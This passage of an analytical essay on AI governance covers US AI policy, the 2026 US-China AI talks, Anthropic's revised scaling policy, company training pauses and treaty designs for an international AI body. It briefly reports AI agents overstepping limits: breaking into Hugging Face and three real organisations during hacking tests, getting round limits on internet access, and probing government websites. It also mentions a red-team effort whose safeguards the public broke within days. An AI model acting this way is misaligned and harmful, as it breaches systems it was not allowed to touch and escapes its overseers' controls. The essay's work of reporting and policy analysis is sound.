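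Even if New York and California keep to their decisions, federal politicians could take away their power to carry them out. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Trump's own approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,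 in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026).

The accord could still do some good. A company that spends money on safety worries that its rivals will not, and it worries less when they all publicly make the same promise on the same day. But a company that breaks the promise loses no legal rights, and this president or the next could lose interest. After only a few months, it is also too early to tell whether the auditors will see enough to find anything wrong.

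### Did the United States and China meet again?

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The published texts differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called it a dialogue on super intelligence, while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026" and called it a dialogue on AI, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported.

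The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

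It is less clear whether officials held the separate round of talks that the September agreement seemed to promise. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the talks for the 27th, but there is no public confirmation that they took place. The two sides met the deadline if the presidents' conversation counts as the "exchange", but it is uncertain whether they did if the agreement required a formal session on AI. An agreement this loosely worded is hard to break, so it is weak evidence that the two sides keep to their decisions.

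The warning channel has a similar problem. Public statements left out who would staff it and what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, they specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line was working about ten weeks later. An AI channel is harder to define because the United States and China must first decide what counts as a serious incident and how much each will reveal about its systems.

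However, the talks have continued despite some strain. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, but the presidents still met three days later. Including the AI dialogue in trade talks gives senior officials a reason to keep meeting, but it may be a risk in the long run because a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the discussion of AI.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

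Companies can make and reverse decisions faster than governments can. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. It kept to the policy at first. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and misuse controls, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

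The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

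Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly and rivals were catching up. Tests had also been less conclusive than expected, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Above all, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

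This last argument is serious, and Anthropic was not alone in making it. OpenAI had said in its safety framework since April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition from rivals was just as likely in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation approached. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

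Anthropic would say that its purpose has not changed and that it has replaced a means that did not work. Claims like this make it hard for outsiders to judge whether an institution has kept to its purpose, and the procedure for changing the policy does not help much. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees give the company some protection from its investors. But nobody outside Anthropic could veto the change, and users or governments who had relied on the promise could not enforce it.

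### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, both companies paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Several of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.

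| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier reinforcement learning | The three breaches | Several weeks, as it reported on 31 August |
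| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got round limits on internet access on 20 September | Until OpenAI was confident of further safeguards |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India based its account on OpenAI's report on the agent, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. According to Reuters (2026), OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in tests.

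These decisions count in the companies' favour. Each pause delayed a company in a fast race, and OpenAI stopped its September work within days, whereas a legislature would have needed months. Oddly, Anthropic had a promise to pause for more than two years without using it, then paused after giving it up. This suggests that a written promise may be a poor guide to what a company does just after an embarrassing incident.

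A promise is more useful when tests have revealed a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and the company would rather carry on. The 2026 pauses offer little evidence of whether companies would keep a promise in that situation, because every one of them followed an incident. They were also narrow or short. In August neither company stopped all of its training, and OpenAI's longest known pause that month ended on the 28th, days before it began releasing its most powerful model.

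### Who can order a pause?

In every case the company decided what to stop and when to start again. Bessent treated this as the proper arrangement. He said in September that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that the laboratories could slow down at any time, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. They can, but a company that chooses to pause also decides what evidence is enough to end the pause, while its investors and customers wait.

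Few outside bodies have the power to require a pause. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Such an order could be expensive for the company, but it would apply to the model's use in Europe, not its training in California. New York and California can fine a developer for failing to publish a plan or report an incident, but these laws do not let regulators hold back a model they think is dangerous. The White House accord lets the companies decide whether to pause. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but that would need a new law and a president willing to sign it.

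An official who loses nothing from a required pause may keep it going too long, and rivals abroad could continue their work. But a required pause would leave the decision to restart with someone who does not profit from it, which a voluntary pause cannot do. OpenAI needed no outside approval, whereas Posiva, however confident it was in its own clay, could not bury fuel at Onkalo until STUK was satisfied.

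## How could a multi-decade AI body be designed?

Several researchers have proposed making AI developers wait for outside approval, as Posiva had to. The proposals differ most on what would happen if the approvers disagreed.

### The main proposals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described four institutions that could grow out of existing ones over years or decades:

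- National regulators would approve the largest training runs in advance, audit data centres and decide whether a company could release the finished model.
- An International AI Agency would set common safety standards, check that countries kept to them and help to share AI's benefits.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.
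- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs itself.

Access to chips is the main incentive to join all four. Belfield would have national regulators bar a training run unless they are satisfied that its risks are low. He left open who would appoint the regulators, how they would vote and how long they would serve.

MIRI, the institute that fears human extinction from AI, has published a more detailed proposal, a full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, the treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point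 operations, the basic calculations in training) and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Companies have already completed runs above the proposed limit, including the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about four times that amount.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would pass their own laws first, and international institutions would then help keep the controls in place. According to the plan, the national measures should hold for the 20 years if governments carry them out correctly. That would be demanding, because 20 years covers five American presidential terms.

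### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a much larger council.

| | Earlier draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 countries: the UN Security Council's five permanent members, and ten that serve staggered two-year terms | The United States and China, who can add others |
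| Most decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Choosing the head of the technical staff | Two-thirds, for a four-year term | Consensus, for a four-year term |
| Money | Dues from all members, on a scale based on the UN's | Dues from council members |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, but it can extend the period | Barred until American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing |
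| Inspecting a suspicious site | Majority | Consensus |

The smaller council is easier to imagine in practice, because neither government would let a group of other countries decide what its companies may build. It also has few veto players, which Scher and colleagues say would keep the treaty flexible, but the two governments are rivals.

The need for consensus also weakens enforcement, because China or the United States could refuse an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to also rely on its own intelligence services, which would help with large data centres but less with small laboratories. Either government could also hold up the budget, much as Congress did at Yucca Mountain. The article on the council proposes no fallback budget and doesn't say who would run the technical staff if the two governments could not agree on a head.

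The treaty's emergency power has a similar problem. If new evidence showed that the limit of 10^24 FLOP was too high, the head of the technical staff could lower it immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so either one could restore the old limit by doing nothing. Raising the limit would also need both governments' approval. Unless both governments came to favor the same change, the limit would probably stay where it started.

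### How would the restrictions end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined older treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Good controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project would also count in favor of lifting them. These conditions are sensible, but people could argue for decades over whether they had been met, and lifting the restrictions would also require consensus.

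Finke recommended a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. If they could not agree on an extension either, the restrictions would presumably lapse.

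Finke's plan therefore lets a government that wants to resume development wait for the date, while MIRI's lets a government that prefers the ban wait indefinitely. Finke's deadline creates a reason to write the conditions early, but it also lets developers prepare to expand on the day the limit ends. Both problems would be smaller if governments raised the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, because each disagreement would be about only the next step.

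The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Both would let a country leave because of extraordinary events, but MIRI's requires 12 months' notice and Finke's only four months. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far had taken about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues were more worried that one departure would set off a race, so their treaty would require a country to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before leaving.

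A government that leaves the treaty because it wants more powerful AI is unlikely to give up its chips willingly. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could get round this by installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. That would make leaving much less attractive, but it would also make the treaty harder to sign, because each country would have to trust the switches and its rival's restraint.

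### Nine members and one training run

An invented case shows how much the decision rule matters. A body with nine members and a 20-year mandate splits 5–4 on whether to let a company start the largest training run so far. The table shows the result under three rules, both when the majority favors the run and when it opposes it.

| Rule | Who can block | Five want the run | Five oppose the run |
|---|---|---|---|
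| Allowed unless all nine agree to stop it | One member can block a restriction | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Barred unless five approve it | Five members can block approval | Goes ahead | Barred |
| Restricted for 90 days, then allowed unless six renew the restriction | Four members can block renewal | Goes ahead after 90 days | Goes ahead after 90 days |

Which side has the fifth vote matters only if the body decides by majority. If it requires consensus, a company needs just one ally among the members to block action, so the body would probably never stop anything. Consensus would also bring back deadlock, since the members could discuss the danger at every meeting for 20 years while companies carried on.

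Majority approval always produces a decision, but a close one may not last, because the same dispute could return with each appointment. A company whose training run is rejected can apply again when a member retires, and opponents of an approved run can try to change the membership before the next application.

The 90-day rule gives members time to study the evidence, but a bare majority that still sees a danger can't extend the restriction. If the body's head can impose a new 90-day restriction as soon as the old one ends, deadlock could instead keep the restriction in place. Four in a row would stop the run for almost a year without the six votes that renewal requires. The rule should therefore require new evidence for a second restriction.

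To see which mistakes each rule makes more likely, suppose that each member judges a run correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Under consensus, the body stops a dangerous run only if all nine members recognise the danger, which has a probability of 0.7^9, or about 4%. For the other rules, the chance that at least k of the nine are right is the sum of C(9,i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(9−i) for i from k to 9, where C(9,i) is the number of ways to choose i members from nine.

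| Rule | Chance of allowing a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus to stop | 96% | Almost none |
| Majority to approve | 10% | 10% |
| Six votes to renew a 90-day restriction | 27%, after 90 days | 3%, though every safe run waits 90 days |

Choosing between majority approval and the 90-day rule means taking a side in the dispute over how dangerous AI is, because the better rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one run in 100 is dangerous and the 90-day wait itself does no harm, majority approval does less harm overall only if allowing a dangerous run is at least 42 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Someone who fears human extinction would readily accept that ratio, but someone who expects AI to bring large medical benefits and only manageable accidents might not.

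An empty seat has the same effect as a vote for the default. If approval still needs five votes, one vacancy raises the chance of stopping a safe run from 10% to 19%, and two raise it to 35%. Under the 90-day rule, one vacancy raises the chance of releasing a dangerous run from 27% to 45%. Anyone who prefers the default therefore has a reason to delay appointments.

The assumption that members err independently is optimistic. Real members would read the same test results, often supplied by the same company, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If a faulty test convinced all nine that a dangerous run was safe, all of these rules would allow it.

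### Long mandates and short rules

A fixed limit on training would go out of date long before a 20-year mandate ended. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. After five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 at the start, which is above the 10^26 that Belfield treated as the threshold for frontier models in 2024. MIRI would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the same rate, that cut-off would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict not only chips but also research on AI methods.

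The body's purpose, powers and appointments can last for decades, but its technical rules need to change every year or so. End dates should apply to permissions rather than safeguards. A technical limit would stay in force until members voted to replace it, while each permission to exceed it would cover one model and expire on a set date. Changes to the body's purpose would go back to national legislatures.

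Staggered terms can keep a government from quickly appointing a majority. If a body's nine members serve nine-year terms and one leaves each year, a government in office for four years can choose only four of them. This gives little protection to a 5–4 decision, since replacing one member of the majority can reverse it. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would stop anyone from creating vacancies by delaying appointments. In the United States, however, a president might now be able to dismiss members before their terms end.

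The body could pay its inspectors from a levy. To protect that funding, it would need a reserve large enough for two years' work, and last year's budget would need to carry over if politicians didn't agree on a new one. A levy on each training run would be a mistake, because the body would lose income whenever it refused one. A levy on the chips that companies own would make its income depend less on its decisions.

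The body could review AI models when they reach certain capabilities. It would publish a set of capability thresholds, measured by tests, before any model reached them. When a model passed one, independent testers would repeat the test, and the company's permission for larger training runs would be suspended until members had voted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommended a treaty that relies more on judgement. Countries would pause AI development when AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* The institutes could then respond to dangers that no test anticipated. However, they mostly belong to governments, which may want their own companies to continue, and the treaty would need a rule for cases where the American and Chinese institutes disagree.

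Incidents could trigger the body's reviews, but it would have to count only serious ones. Finke reports that one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day, and if the body counted them all it would never finish a review. Incidents are also easier to use as a reason for tightening limits than for relaxing them. If few incidents occur in a year while models are restricted, that is little evidence of what unrestricted models would do, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

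**Temporary emergency powers.** One person should be able to stop a run quickly, because nine members or two governments may need weeks to examine the evidence. In the invented case, letting five of the nine members renew the restriction, instead of requiring six, would cut the chance of releasing a dangerous run from 27% to 10% but raise the chance of holding back a safe one from 3% to 10%. Five votes seems right for an emergency if each renewal also expires and the members publish their reasons.

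### Objections to a powerful AI body

A body that licenses AI needs people who understand the technology, many of whom have worked, or hope to work, for the companies it would regulate. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, whether or not doing so reduces the danger. Rules on changing jobs, published test results and independent funding would all help prevent industry capture. People who want AI stopped may also try to capture the body by seeking seats on it or lobbying to keep limits that have served their purpose.

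Belfield's allied partnership raises this concern most directly, since the governments that license AI would also own a share of the project building it. He argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state, and he may be right. But the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it had put promotion first. If governments join such a project, a separate regulator should license it.

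Other critics fear the power of the body itself. MIRI's proposed treaty would track chips, restrict research and monitor the employment of some scientists. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that if other methods failed, states would have the right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The council would review such an operation afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

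Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but reply that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This is a good reply to anyone who shares their forecast, but a weaker one to people who doubt that superintelligence is close, who would be accepting new surveillance now to avoid a danger that may never arrive. A body that licensed only the largest runs and had to defend its decisions in court would be easier for both groups to accept.

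A long mandate could also entrench mistakes. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, technical staff would keep a list of approved training methods, and medium-sized training runs could use only those methods. The list should keep out dangerous methods, but either government could also veto adding a new method that made AI safer. Scher and colleagues reply that the halt has to be long because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and that the treaty lets the technical staff exempt safe uses such as medical technology. The exemptions help, but either government could veto them too. A better safeguard would be to let researchers test new methods in small, supervised runs without waiting for both governments' approval.

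Countries outside the agreement are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Belfield proposes controlling chips. Many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This gives the countries that control the supply a strong position for now, but they would lose it as others learned to make chips or to train models with fewer of them.

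Controlling chips can also look unfair. Hatz reports the criticism that a "club" of advanced countries would deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime did. In MIRI's treaty, amendments would take effect once the council's members agreed, so other countries would have to follow rules they had no vote on. Hatz also describes the argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. By that argument, an AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers see a similar interest in holding back.

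Weak measurement affects all of these designs. A regulator can count FLOP before a training run starts, but FLOP only roughly predict what the model will be able to do. Tests measure ability more directly, but they require an existing model and can make it seem safer than it is. Finke describes a system whose developers paid people to try to make it produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

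A regulator can do better by using several measures together, and treating a pass as permission for the next step only, than by following the usual advice to set low limits with a wide margin. Low limits reduce the danger, but they also block more harmless training runs and give companies a stronger case against the body. The regulator would still make mistakes, so it also needs the power to recall a model after release. A recall works only if the developer has not published the weights.

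### Who should do what?

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, divides the work among several bodies. A council could make the political decisions, a commission could give scientific advice, and an agency could set standards and check on countries. The proposal also includes a joint research laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The division separates the people who assess the evidence from those who decide how to respond. But if every body had to agree before anything happened, any one of them could cause deadlock.

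An advisory panel is the easiest of these to set up, because governments give up no power to it. It could define the test levels, warn when a model had passed one, and publish evidence. Its members need secure terms and access to company data more than they need a voting rule, since they can publish their disagreements instead of resolving them.

A national regulator, unlike the panel, could stop a training run. It could license training, inspect data centres and hold back a release, and courts could enforce its decisions and correct its mistakes. The nine-member body is best suited to this role. In a treaty with nine equal votes, five smaller countries could outvote the United States and China together, which neither would accept. But a national regulator has little power over models trained abroad, and its government may weaken it if foreign rivals pull ahead.

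Only a treaty body could give rival governments some confidence that the others were following the rules. It could track chips, inspect data centres and pass on warnings. It would probably have to start small, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did. Belfield notes that the agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

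A treaty body would also be less prone to deadlock if it didn't have to approve each training run. It could instead check that every large run had a licence from a national regulator and that the regulator had carried out the agreed tests. If the United States and China disagreed about changing the treaty, each country's regulator would continue licensing runs, and any run it refused would still be barred.
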